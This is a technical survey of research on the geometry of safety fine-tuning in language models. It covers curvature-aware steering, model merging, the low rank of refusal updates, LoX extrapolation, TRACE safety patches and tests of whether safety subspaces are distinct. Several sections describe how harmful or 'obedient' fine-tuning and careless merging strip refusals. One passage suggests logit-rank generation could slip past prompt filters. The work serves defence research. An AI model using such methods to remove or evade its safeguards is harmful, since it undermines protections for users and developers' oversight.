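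Adding β to a model's mean coordinates isn't always possible, because they must remain an average of token vectors. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps, each along (H + αI)⁻¹β, where α is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse favors directions that affect the outputs less. The constant keeps the calculation stable when the model is nearly certain of the next token and H is close to zero in most directions.

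The experiments also tested grammatical changes in Gemma-3-4B, in addition to the switch from English to French, and changes of color and object in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. Dual steering again disturbed the other probabilities less than Euclidean steering did and better preserved their ranking. In one image test, Euclidean steering from "cat" to "dog" temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top result. Euclidean steering worked fairly well when nearly all the probability was already on matched pairs. The theory assumes a probe that measures the concept correctly even in hidden states far from its training data, which real probes may not do.

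Most steering happens in earlier layers. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to these layers by replacing H with G and carrying the probe back through the Jacobian to get q = Jᵀβ. The step is then proportional to G⁻¹q, with a small constant to keep the inverse stable. With curvatures of 100 and 0.01 and q = (1, 1), a Euclidean step that raises the probe score by 0.1 changes the output distribution by 0.125 nats. The best step gets the same increase almost entirely from the low-curvature direction and changes the distribution by 0.00005 nats.

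The gains in real models were much smaller than in this example. Wang and colleagues steered three kinds of verb ending and compared methods when each changed the concept by the same amount. Replacing G with ordinary distance raised the divergence among unrelated tokens by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. Steering with G did better in 70–87% of cases, depending on the model. For the two larger models, these results cover only early and middle layers, where Picozzi also found the correction most useful.

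None of these steering tests measured refusals. The closest is Picozzi's experiment on sycophancy in small instruction-tuned models, where the Fisher correction reduced unintended changes on neutral prompts by a factor of 8 to 74 for the same average change in sycophancy. A refusal direction may behave differently, because refusing affects a whole response and has no natural token pairs like "father" and "mother".

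### Merging models by their outputs

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task arithmetic, in which the merged model is the base model plus a weighted sum of task vectors. Plain averaging of n models fine-tuned from the same base is the special case in which every vector has weight 1/n. Under the first-order formula, adding small vectors multiplies their tilts, which suggests why merging can work.

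In *DivMerge*, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) use an earlier term, weight disentanglement, for the ideal result of merging, in which each task vector changes the outputs only for its own task's prompts. The merged model then behaves like the right specialist on each task. To first order, disentanglement requires each vector to be at right angles to the gradients of every response to the other tasks' prompts. A disentangled safety vector would change answers to harmful questions without affecting answers to coding questions.

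Plain averaging can fail when models are sensitive to different weights. Suppose model A has a value of 0.1 for some weight, with a curvature of 100, and model B has a value of 0, with a curvature of 0.01. Their average, 0.05, is 0.125 nats from A, although B would hardly change if it took A's value. Fisher merging, another method from 2022, weights each model's parameters by its Fisher information:

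merged = (Σ Fᵢ)⁻¹ Σ Fᵢθᵢ

In the example, this gives 0.09999, which is almost no distance from A and about 0.00005 nats from B. The formula minimizes the sum of the local approximations to KL(modelᵢ‖merged), so it is meant to average the models' behavior rather than their weights. In practice, researchers usually keep only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix, which ignores interactions between weights.

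Averaging can also fail when different weights produce the same outputs. A LoRA update BA stays the same if both factors change sign, since (−B)(−A) = BA. Two copies of a model that store the update as (B, A) and (−B, −A) therefore behave identically, but averaging their factors gives zero and erases the update. Fisher weighting doesn't remove this problem in general, because it still averages the particular weights each model has.

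da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, address this by treating equivalent sets of weights as a single point. A Fréchet average is the point with the smallest total squared distance from the models, for any chosen definition of distance. With ordinary distance, it is the plain average. Their method first transforms the LoRA factors into the closest equivalent versions, then averages them along curved paths. They also derive Fisher merging as an approximation to a Fréchet average of Gaussian distributions centered on each model's weights.

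A third problem is that averaging tends to shorten vectors. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. In *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher-Rao Manifold*, Wang, Ye and Yin (2026) aim to minimize squared Fisher–Rao distance, which for nearby models is about twice the KL divergence, but computing this is impractical for a large model. Instead, they scale each block of weights to length 1, average the blocks on a sphere, and restore a typical length. This preserves the length of the weights but does not necessarily average the models' output distributions.

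Touayouch and colleagues keep the task arithmetic formula but choose its coefficients by comparing output distributions directly. They minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the merged model and each specialist on that specialist's prompts. This symmetric divergence is the average KL divergence from each of the two distributions to the distribution that averages their probabilities. The method needs sample prompts but no correct answers, and 25 samples were enough for it to outperform methods that used no data.

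*Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) combines a curvature estimate with a small set of directions taken from the task vectors. The table compares the four recent methods with plain averaging or basic task arithmetic, and with the best competing method in the same experiment. Scores are not comparable across rows.

| Geometric method | Models merged | Plain averaging or task arithmetic | Best competing method | Geometric method's score |
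|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical average | 2 Qwen2.5-14B models | 57.7% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Spherical average | 5 Qwen2.5-14B models | 54.2% | 55.7% | 61.0% |
| Fréchet average of LoRA updates | 8 image classifiers | 63.8% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| Curvature within a subspace | 8 image classifiers | 65.3% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| Matching output distributions | Pairs of Qwen2.5-0.5B classifiers | 88.5% | 94.1% | 99.2% |

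Geometric merging beat plain averaging every time, but in the two image experiments other methods achieved most of the same gain. The best competitor to Lu and colleagues' method used the same directions but ignored curvature, and it scored only 1.1 points lower. Ordinary Fisher merging scored 53.9% in that experiment, well below plain averaging. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its crude diagonal approximation.

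Lu and colleagues also prove that, within their quadratic approximation, curvature-aware and flat averaging are equally good if all the models have the same curvature, if their task vectors are identical, or if differences in curvature are uncorrelated with differences between the vectors. They derive a measure of the possible benefit that can be calculated in advance. Within each model, this measure rose with the number of directions, but it did not predict which model would benefit most. The largest of three image models had the highest value and the smallest gain, possibly because its merged versions were already close to the specialists' accuracy.

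The main experiments in all four papers measured accuracy on classification, reasoning, knowledge or text generation tasks, and none measured whether a merged model still refused harmful requests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their spherical method does not resolve the safety problems that can come from combining models trained under different alignment constraints. High average accuracy is weak evidence that a merged model still refuses such requests. If a developer estimated curvature from coding and math prompts, the loss would appear flat with respect to weights that mattered only for refusals, and the merge could overwrite them with almost no drop in measured accuracy.

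### Where the local picture stops

The Fisher matrix measures curvature at one point, and the curvature changes during training. For a single refusal logit, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. It rises from 0.09 in the base model of the three-response example to 0.22 in the aligned model. If training continued until the model refused 99.9% of the time, the curvature would fall to 0.001, and a small change in the logit in either direction would barely affect the outputs. Curvature measured before safety training therefore may not predict the effect of further fine-tuning well.

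Picozzi derives the next term in the expansion, which grows with the cube of the step. One part comes from the skewness of the changes in the logits, and the other from the network's own nonlinearity. If the logits move in a straight line, only the first part applies to the three-response example. Adding it raises the estimate for the full step from 0.63 to 0.97 nats, which is closer to the true value of 0.91 but now too high.

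His steering experiments show a similar loss of accuracy. He predicted how much less the Fisher step would disturb unrelated outputs than the Euclidean step, then measured the advantage at three step sizes. The measured advantage was 92% of the prediction for the smallest steps, 86% for steps three times as large and 76% for steps ten times as large. The Fisher step remained better on average, and recomputing the matrix after every small step preserved a large advantage along longer paths.

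Picozzi also applied the method to weights, using the Fisher matrix to guide LoRA training in a 70-million-parameter model. At the same improvement on the training task, a standard optimizer with a KL penalty changed the outputs on 16 held-out prompts about 1.6 times as much as the Fisher-guided training did. He notes that this doesn't show that the method would preserve safety behavior. The experiment also doesn't test whether ½δᵀFδ predicts the effect of a finished safety delta. Researchers can measure that divergence directly by running the models before and after fine-tuning, so the formula is more useful for choosing the next small step.

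The local formulas also fail for large moves between equivalent sets of weights. Suppose again that the refusal logit is the product of two weights, now 1 and 4. Changing them to 4 and 1 leaves the logit at 4, but the first-order formula predicts an increase of 9. Averaging the two versions gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5 and a logit of 6.25, so the merged model refuses more often than either original.

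## Why are safety edits often low-rank?

Papers often describe safety fine-tuning as a low-rank change, but the description can refer to three separate claims:

- The trained delta is low-rank: ordinary training, though free to change every weight, changes each matrix mainly in a few directions.
- A low-rank delta is sufficient: some change confined to a few directions would make the model refuse, whether or not ordinary training finds it.
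- The log-ratio is low-rank: in a table of log-ratios with a row for each prompt and a column for each response, a few patterns account for almost everything.

The evidence is strong for sufficiency, mixed for the trained delta and mostly indirect for the log-ratio.

### Stable rank

Counting the pieces needed to reach 99% of the sum of squared singular values, as Jain and colleagues do, gives a lot of influence to weak directions. A common alternative is the stable rank, which divides the same sum by the largest squared singular value:

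stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The earlier two-by-two example, with singular values 2 and 0.2, has a stable rank of 4.04/4, or 1.01. A matrix with 100 equal singular values has a stable rank of 100.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 4,000 of 0.1. Its stable rank is 1.4, but it takes 3,861 pieces to reach 99% of the sum of squared singular values. A high stable rank does mean that many pieces are needed, because no piece can contribute more than the strongest one. A matrix with a stable rank of 50 needs at least 50 pieces to reach 99%.

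### What unrestricted training produces

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, fine-tuned all the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on harmful requests paired with refusals. The resulting weight delta had a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers. That is far below the 1,280 or so of a random square matrix as wide as this model (5,120), but far above the one or two directions one might expect from the literature on refusal.

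Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the delta lies in its strongest directions in *LoX*. They trained the pre-trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on up to 65,600 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, then computed the singular value decomposition of each matrix's delta. They report ratios of lengths, so the table shows the squares of those ratios, which are shares of the sum of squared singular values. The shares are for the largest training set, next to theoretical values for a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the size of the model's attention matrices.

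| Strongest directions kept | Share of the trained delta | Share of a random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 9% |
| 500 | 65% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 89% |

The top ten directions hold about 15 times as much of the delta as they would in a random matrix, but most of the delta lies outside them. A typical matrix would need more than 2,000 directions to capture 99% of it. These updates are closer to a few strong directions on top of a broad tail than to a low-rank change.

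### Small changes that are enough

The broad tail matters little for refusals. Perin and colleagues added only the top few directions of the delta back to the pre-trained weights and tested the result on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Six directions per matrix were enough to bring the rate of fully harmful answers to 0% in the model trained on the most data, and three were enough in the other models. These directions make up less than a sixth of the delta by squared size, but they reproduced its measured effect on safety. This test did not compare the truncated and fully trained models in other ways, such as the quality of their helpful answers.

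Xue and Mirzasoleiman reached a similar result by restricting the training itself, using rank-1 LoRA on the feed-forward layers of three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones but kept nearly all of their reasoning ability, which full fine-tuning reduced. Higher ranks did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning on the 14-billion-parameter model. Changing only one type of matrix in 16 of that model's 48 layers worked almost as well as changing it in all of them. The safety tests used direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks.

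A low-rank change can also restore refusals after unrestricted training has removed them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, imagine a company that lets customers fine-tune its aligned model and then adds the same safety patch to every customer's version. To make the patch, they alternate between two steps:

1. Update all the model's weights on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples, imitating a customer who is eroding its safety.
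2. Freeze those weights and train a rank-64 LoRA update to bring back refusals without hurting ordinary tasks.

The patch therefore has to work on a series of increasingly damaged models. Li and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B fully fine-tuned on other data. After training on purely harmful examples, the models gave safe responses to 2–18% of harmful requests. Adding the patch raised the rate to 100% in all six cases. When the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the patched models were safe at least 94% of the time, and their accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' accuracy.

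Low rank alone does not explain this success. In an ablation test, a patch of the same rank trained only on the original aligned model raised safety from 9.6% to 16.0%, compared with 100% for the full method. Li and colleagues also tested only one choice of rank, so the smallest sufficient rank is unknown. Every refusal in the patch's training data was the same sentence, which makes the target unusually simple. The study also did not test requests that are hard to classify as harmful or harmless.

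### Rank one in how many places?

A fourth experiment found that one direction was not enough. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposed SAILS, which uses a sparse autoencoder to choose LoRA's starting directions. SAILS selects features whose average activation differs between safe and unsafe responses and combines their directions in the model's activations into a small subspace. It then initializes B, the LoRA matrix that determines the directions in which the update can change a layer's output, with this subspace.

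On the pre-trained Gemma-2-2B, performance depended strongly on rank:

| LoRA rank | Safe responses | Fully harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 91.5% | 11.2% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 8.6% |
| 16 | 96.8% | 2.6% |
| 32 | 92.4% | 6.6% |

The untrained model gave safe responses 52.8% of the time, so training at rank 1 produced about three-quarters of the largest improvement. Ordinary LoRA at rank 16 reached 87.6% and full fine-tuning reached 89.2%, which suggests that the starting directions mattered at least as much as the rank.

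The conflict with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result arises partly because LoRA's rank applies to each matrix separately. A rank-1 update to all three feed-forward matrices in 48 layers contains 144 rank-one pieces, while SAILS at rank 1 changed only four layers of Gemma. Rank is therefore a poor measure of how much a whole network changed unless the number of matrices is also given. The starting points also differed, since the reasoning models could already follow instructions, whereas Gemma had to learn to behave like an assistant and to refuse at the same time.

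Wang and colleagues offer a theorem for why one direction is insufficient. The difference between the average safe and unsafe activations is a single vector, so if safety depends on r independent features, it can recover only one of the r dimensions. This is correct, but it applies to a method that returns only one direction, and ordinary LoRA can learn several. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder separates concepts cleanly. Training then moved the subspace by an average angle of 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model, so the interpretable directions were a useful starting point but do not fully describe the trained subspace.

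Some of the safe responses were also strange. One SAILS model answered a request about drug smuggling with a question about the user's favorite superhero, followed by a statement that it didn't understand. Making a model unhelpful in this way may require fewer directions than teaching it to refuse well.

### Extrapolating the strongest directions

If a few directions carry most of the effect on refusals, strengthening them might make the model safer. LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, does this without further training:

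new weights = base weights + ΔW + α · (the part of ΔW in its top k directions)

In the main experiment, Perin and colleagues used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which made the top six directions 2.25 times as strong. They then fine-tuned the model on other data. The table shows how often it gave fully harmful answers afterwards.

| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | 11% | 0% |
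| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 84% | 42% |

The method did not always work. For Mistral-7B, it lowered the rate after training on Alpaca by only three points. For a Llama model aligned with less data, it raised the rate after training on the obedience examples from 69% to 81%. The extrapolation also reduced helpfulness before any further training, from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and the model answered some harmful requests with just "No" or "None".

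Perin and colleagues found that extrapolating the top directions worked better than extrapolating the whole delta. But at the same α, extrapolating the whole delta moves the weights much further. The top six directions make up less than 39% of the delta's length, so adding 1.25 times that part is a slightly shorter step than adding half of the full delta. After training on the obedience examples, the model with the top six directions added gave harmful answers 42% of the time, averaged over three runs that ranged from 12% to 77%, and the model with half the full delta added did so 51% of the time. A comparison at rank 100 is more convincing. Adding the top 100 directions with a multiplier of 1 gave a rate of 7%, compared with 86% for a somewhat longer step along the full delta.

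Their explanation is that further fine-tuning counteracts the top directions. After training on math, the length of the weight change within the top ten directions fell from 0.387 to 0.218 of its total length. But this ratio also falls when training adds weight changes in other directions, so the drop doesn't show that the safety delta was erased. For example, adding an unrelated update 1.5 times as long as the safety delta, at right angles to it and outside the top ten directions, would reduce the ratio to 0.215 and leave the safety delta intact.

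### When the reward has few features

The log-ratio might be simple even when the weight delta is not. Suppose the reward for response y to prompt x depends on K features of the response, with weights that vary by prompt:

r(x, y) = w₁(x)f₁(y) + … + w_K(x)f_K(y)

Substituting this into the formula for the tilt gives:

log-ratio(x, y) = [w₁(x)f₁(y) + … + w_K(x)f_K(y)]/β − log Z(x)

Each term multiplies a number that depends on the prompt by a number that depends on the response, so it forms a rank-one table. This includes the normalizer, which is log Z(x) times 1. The full table is the sum of K + 1 of these tables, so its rank is at most K + 1 for any base model.

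Take a single feature, compliance, equal to 1 if the response complies and 0 otherwise. Let β = 1, and let the reward for complying be −log 12 for a dangerous request, −log 3 for a borderline one and 0 for a harmless one. For simplicity, suppose the base model refuses, deflects and complies with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on all three. The log-ratios are:

| Prompt | Refuse | Deflect | Comply |
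|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +0.80 | +0.80 | −1.69 |
| Borderline | +0.51 | +0.51 | −0.59 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the minimal model from earlier. The table has rank 2, as the bound allows. Subtracting each row's refusal entry removes the normalizer and leaves a rank-1 table whose only nonzero entries are −2.48 and −1.10, both in the last column.

This works because the columns are categories. If they were actual texts, whether a response complies would also depend on the prompt. Instructions for picking a lock comply with a request about locks but not with one about explosives. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 answers, each answer complies with a different prompt and no other, and the reward penalizes all compliance equally. If the answers are listed in the same order as their prompts, the penalties lie along the diagonal of the table, so its rank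 is at least 999.

A reward for refusing avoids most of this problem, because "I can't help with that" is a refusal to any request. Rewarding refusals and penalizing compliance can therefore produce tables of very different rank, even if the resulting behavior is similar. Much of the difference comes from pairs that a model would almost never produce, such as a lock-picking answer to a question about explosives, so the measured rank depends on whether the researcher includes them.

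The bound also assumes that training reaches the tilt and that the reward depends on few features. A learned reward model may depend on tone, length and many other features besides safety.

*Diff Mining* (2026) studies differences in logits between fine-tuned and original models. In one version of Qwen3 1.7B, called Cake Bake, fine-tuning raised the logit of the token "cake" in almost every context. If it had raised each token's logit by an amount that stayed the same in every context, the table of logit differences would have rank 1. But other tokens rose less consistently, and the largest differences depended strongly on the position in the text, so a single pattern can't describe the whole table. These models were not trained for safety.

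### The low rank that every model has

Some of the low rank comes from the model's architecture. Each logit is the dot product of a token vector and the final hidden state, so the rank of a table of next-token logits cannexceed the width of that state. Llama-2-7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If fine-tuning leaves the token vectors unchanged, the log-ratio table has rank at most 4,097, where the extra one again comes from normalization. If fine-tuning changes them, the limit is 8,193. These limits apply to any fine-tuning, so only a much lower rank could be evidence about safety training.

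The limits do not extend to longer responses. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) study a larger table in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each row is a history, such as a prompt, and each column pairs a future, which is text placed after the history, with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after both texts, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A model's logit rank is the highest rank such a table can have. The hidden width limits the rank of the columns for any one future, but the limit for 10,000 futures is 10,000 times the width, which is no restriction in practice.

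These tables covered up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with 50 likely tokens kept for each future. In several open models, the singular values followed a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7b, α was 0.536. The sum of squared singular values, Σ i^(−2α), converges only if α is greater than ½. Above that threshold, some fixed rank gives a good approximation however large the table grows, while below it the necessary rank grows with the table. In an untrained version of OLMo-1b, α was 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training and not just from the architecture.

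"Low" is relative here. If the power law with α = 0.536 continued indefinitely, capturing half of the sum of squared singular values, excluding the largest as the fit does, would take about 9,000 rank-one pieces. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports that the average error of a rank-d approximation for OLMo2-1b fell roughly as d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank.

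The structure is still strong enough to use for generating text. Golowich and colleagues wrote one prompt's row as a weighted sum of other prompts' rows, then generated a continuation by combining the model's logits on those other prompts. The continuations were recognizable even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense. They suggest that an attacker might use the method to get past filters that look for harmful prompts, but they did not test this.

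They compared different models and found that the main patterns among histories overlapped, but they did not compare any base model with its aligned version. The rank of a difference is at most the sum of the two ranks, so if a base model and its aligned version each have a table close to rank R, their log-ratio table is close to rank 2R or less. An approximately low-rank log-ratio would therefore be unsurprising even if safety training had no special structure. A log-ratio with a much lower rank than either model's own table would be informative.

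### Reusing what the base model knows

Another explanation is that safety training connects features that pre-training has already built. Suppose harmful requests move a layer's hidden state along a direction v, and later layers produce a refusal when the state moves along another direction, u. Safety training would then only need to add the rank-one update c·uvᵀ to a single weight matrix, so that movement along v causes movement along u and triggers a refusal.

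Earlier evidence supports parts of this account. Pre-trained models could already continue refusals, and Chen and colleagues' retrained final layer could work only because the hidden states already distinguished harmful requests. The account would also explain why rank 1 worked so well in reasoning models that had already learned to act as assistants. Messenger's measurements fit the account less well, because harmful and harmless prompts lay much closer together in models without safety training. Training may therefore have to sharpen the distinction as well as use it. The directions involved may not be specific to safety, because a feature learned in pre-training may already have other uses.

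### Why simple behavior need not mean a simple weight delta

None of these explanations implies that unrestricted training will produce a low-rank weight delta. For example, shuffling all the neurons in a hidden layer leaves every log-ratio at zero, as the earlier swap of two neurons did, but the weight delta can have almost full rank.

The implication fails in the other direction too. Suppose a rank-one update makes a layer write the value 1, 2 or 3 along some direction for three different prompts, where it used to write 0. In the next layer, three neurons respond to this value only above 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each raises the logit of a different response. The changes in the logits are:

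| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

This table has rank 3, and with more neurons and prompts the rank could be as high as we like. The rank of the log-ratio table is directly linked to the rank of the weight change only when the change is in the final layer. In that case, the rank of the next-token table is at most one higher than the rank of the weight change.

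The reuse account shows that a rank-one solution could exist, but it doesn't explain why training would find one. Each token position contributes a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, the outer product of the activation entering the layer and the error signal at its output. The gradient for a batch of 25,000 tokens is the sum of 25,000 such terms. When many examples need the same correction, their terms reinforce one another and can produce a few strong directions. Details of topic and wording add weaker ones.

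The optimizer can raise the rank of the change further. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its first step depends almost entirely on the gradients' signs. A matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5, −1.5), (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) has rank 2, but replacing each entry with its sign gives a matrix of rank 3. With the same pattern, a matrix of width 1,000 would go from rank 2 to rank 1,000.

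Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyze another possible cause in a linear model that learns one task and then a second. The second task's inputs contain a strong signal in some directions and faint noise in the directions that mattered for the first. Because the noise never helps with the second task, a model trained without restrictions eventually learns to ignore those directions, which erases what it learned for the first task. The weight delta equals the new solution minus the old one, so its rank can be as high as the sum of the two solutions' ranks, even if the new task needs only rank 1.

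LoRA has to use its limited rank for the largest improvements, so it learns the new task first. Any leftover rank goes towards erasing the old task. Under the analysis's assumptions, the resulting loss on the old task is at most proportional to the leftover rank divided by the stable rank of the old solution. With three leftover ranks and a stable rank of 118.5, that loss is at most about 2.5% of the loss from always predicting zero.

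This matches their experiments if reasoning is a high-rank ability and refusal a low-rank one. It may also explain why LoRA failed to give a good trade-off for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the ability to preserve was instruction following. They suggest that instruction following has a lower rank than reasoning, but they infer this from the result. The model was also much smaller than the others, which alone could have caused the failure.

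### The missing control

Hu and colleagues found that updates of rank one or two could adapt GPT-3 to ordinary tasks, so refusals are not the only behavior that a low-rank change can produce. Neither Perin and colleagues nor Xue and Mirzasoleiman compare the rank of the trained safety delta with that of a similar non-safety update. Its stable rank of 40 to 100 might therefore be unusually low for a change of that size, or it might be typical.

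A fair test would start several copies of one base model and train each on a different kind of data, such as refusals, math, or a new writing style. The training runs should use the same optimizer and the same number and length of examples, and researchers should compare the copies when their weight deltas have equal norm. It would also help to compare them at equal KL divergence, because a few highly sensitive directions in the Fisher matrix could make any change look simple.

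For each copy, the researchers could then report the stable rank of the weight delta, the smallest rank that preserves the trained behavior, and the rank of the log-ratio table on the same prompts and responses. Refusals are uniform, so a copy trained to give one fixed reply to questions about sports would be an especially good control. If its ranks matched those of the safety-trained copy, the low rank would come from the uniformity of the response rather than anything specific to safety.

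## Are the low-rank directions specific to safety?

A few directions in each weight matrix can be enough to make a model refuse, but they might matter just as much for math or following instructions. If they served only safety, a developer could identify this safety subspace once and remove the part of every later update that fell inside it. Customers could then fine-tune the model without weakening its refusals or losing any benefit of their training.

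The defense removes part of an update by projection. Suppose the safety delta changes a layer's output mainly along the direction (1, 1), and further fine-tuning would change that output by (3, 1). The second change is the sum of (2, 2), along the safety direction, and (1, −1), at right angles to it. The developer subtracts (2, 2) and keeps (1, −1). For a whole matrix, let the columns of U be the k strongest output directions of the safety delta. Then UUᵀΔW is the part of an update ΔW inside the safety subspace, and ΔW − UUᵀΔW is the rest. In the example, the removed part makes up 80% of the update's squared length, and removing it preserves performance on the new task only if that part contributed nothing to the task.

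### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took candidate subspaces from two kinds of weight differences. The first was the difference between a public aligned model and its base model. The second was the change in a base model's weights after they fine-tuned it only on safe responses, to isolate safety from everything else in a chatbot's training.

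They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful responses and kept only the part of each update inside the candidate safety subspace. As controls, they repeated this with subspaces of the same dimension, built from directions chosen at random from either the delta's singular vectors or those of a random matrix. Neither update was concentrated in the candidate safety subspace. The share of each update's squared size inside it rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for the random subspaces.

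The effects on behavior were less even. The table shows how much of each update's effect remained with half the directions, calculated from the rounded scores for the public aligned models. The effect of math training is the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, and the effect of harmful training is the rise in harmfulness on AdvBench, scored on a scale of 1 to 5. The random directions come from the delta's own singular vectors.

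| Model | Math gain, top directions | Math gain, random directions | Rise in harm, top directions | Rise in harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The top directions beat the random ones for both kinds of training in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior is generally sensitive to these directions, whatever the training is for. The directions may still be partly specific to safety, since their advantage was larger for harm than for math in four of the five models. In Llama-2 7B, it was 31 percentage points for harm and 10 for math. Some of the math gains were small, so these differences are rough.

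A defense has to remove the safety directions from an update that mixes useful and harmful learning. In a test of this, the training data was 20% harmful examples and 80% math. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random ones but lowered math accuracy more sharply, so removing a random subspace worked slightly better. The weight-space results were similar for a model that the researchers aligned with DPO, and no single layer of the smallest Qwen model separated safety from math.

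The subspaces meant to isolate safety did not isolate it well. Training Llama-2 7B on safe responses lowered its harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat version, so the delta from this training reflected only a small safety improvement. The chat model's delta also included many changes unrelated to safety.

### What shared subspaces can show

Some other set of directions might still be specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. For each update, they took the smallest set of output directions that held a chosen fraction of its squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions for two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

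overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂) divided by the number of dimensions, so two sets of 400 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.1.

All pairs of subspaces overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful fine-tuning pair did not have the highest overlap in any model or layer. If safety had its own region of the weights, this pair should overlap the most, because both kinds of training would change that region, in opposite ways. For the aligned models, the math and harmful updates overlapped the most. These two started from the same weights and used the same training settings, which may explain part of their similarity. That shared setup cannot explain why, in the models trained only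 on safe responses, the safety update overlapped far more with the math update than with the harmful one.

Two updates can share a subspace and still have different effects within it. For example, the matrices [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and [[0, 1], [1, 0]] have the same output subspace, so their overlap is 1, but their entrywise inner product is 0, so they are orthogonal as weight changes.

The same problem affects a test on activations, which compared the subspaces of hidden states for math prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the one for math. But suppose the hidden states for harmful prompts cluster around (5, 1) and those for harmless prompts around (5, −1), with some spread in each cluster. Both clusters span the plane, so the overlap is 1, even though the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes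 them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with steering a model along a refusal direction. The evidence counts against a stable subspace used only for safety, but not against the much weaker claim that some direction separates harmful from harmless prompts.

### Why strong directions tend to be general

The way gradients form may be part of the explanation. Each token's contribution to the gradient combines an incoming activation with an error signal. The activation depends only on the model and the text, so the training objective affects just the error signal. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, therefore expected updates to favor the input directions in which activations vary most, whatever the objective.

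The query and key matrices determine how much weight attention gives each token. Across 14 comparisons between base and aligned models, the 50 main activation directions held 2.08 times as much of the weight changes in these matrices as chance would predict. The ratio was 3.30 for a late stretch of ordinary pre-training in a 410-million-parameter model. Continuing to train that model on plain text, on preferred responses or with DPO produced the same kind of concentration.

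The effect is modest. In a model of width 4,096, 50 directions would hold 2.4% of the update even at twice their chance share. The mechanism can account for only some of what Ponkshe and colleagues found, because it constrains input directions and they compared output directions.

### Safety training that spares other abilities

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, using either full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show the contrast most clearly:

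| Training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety and general data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

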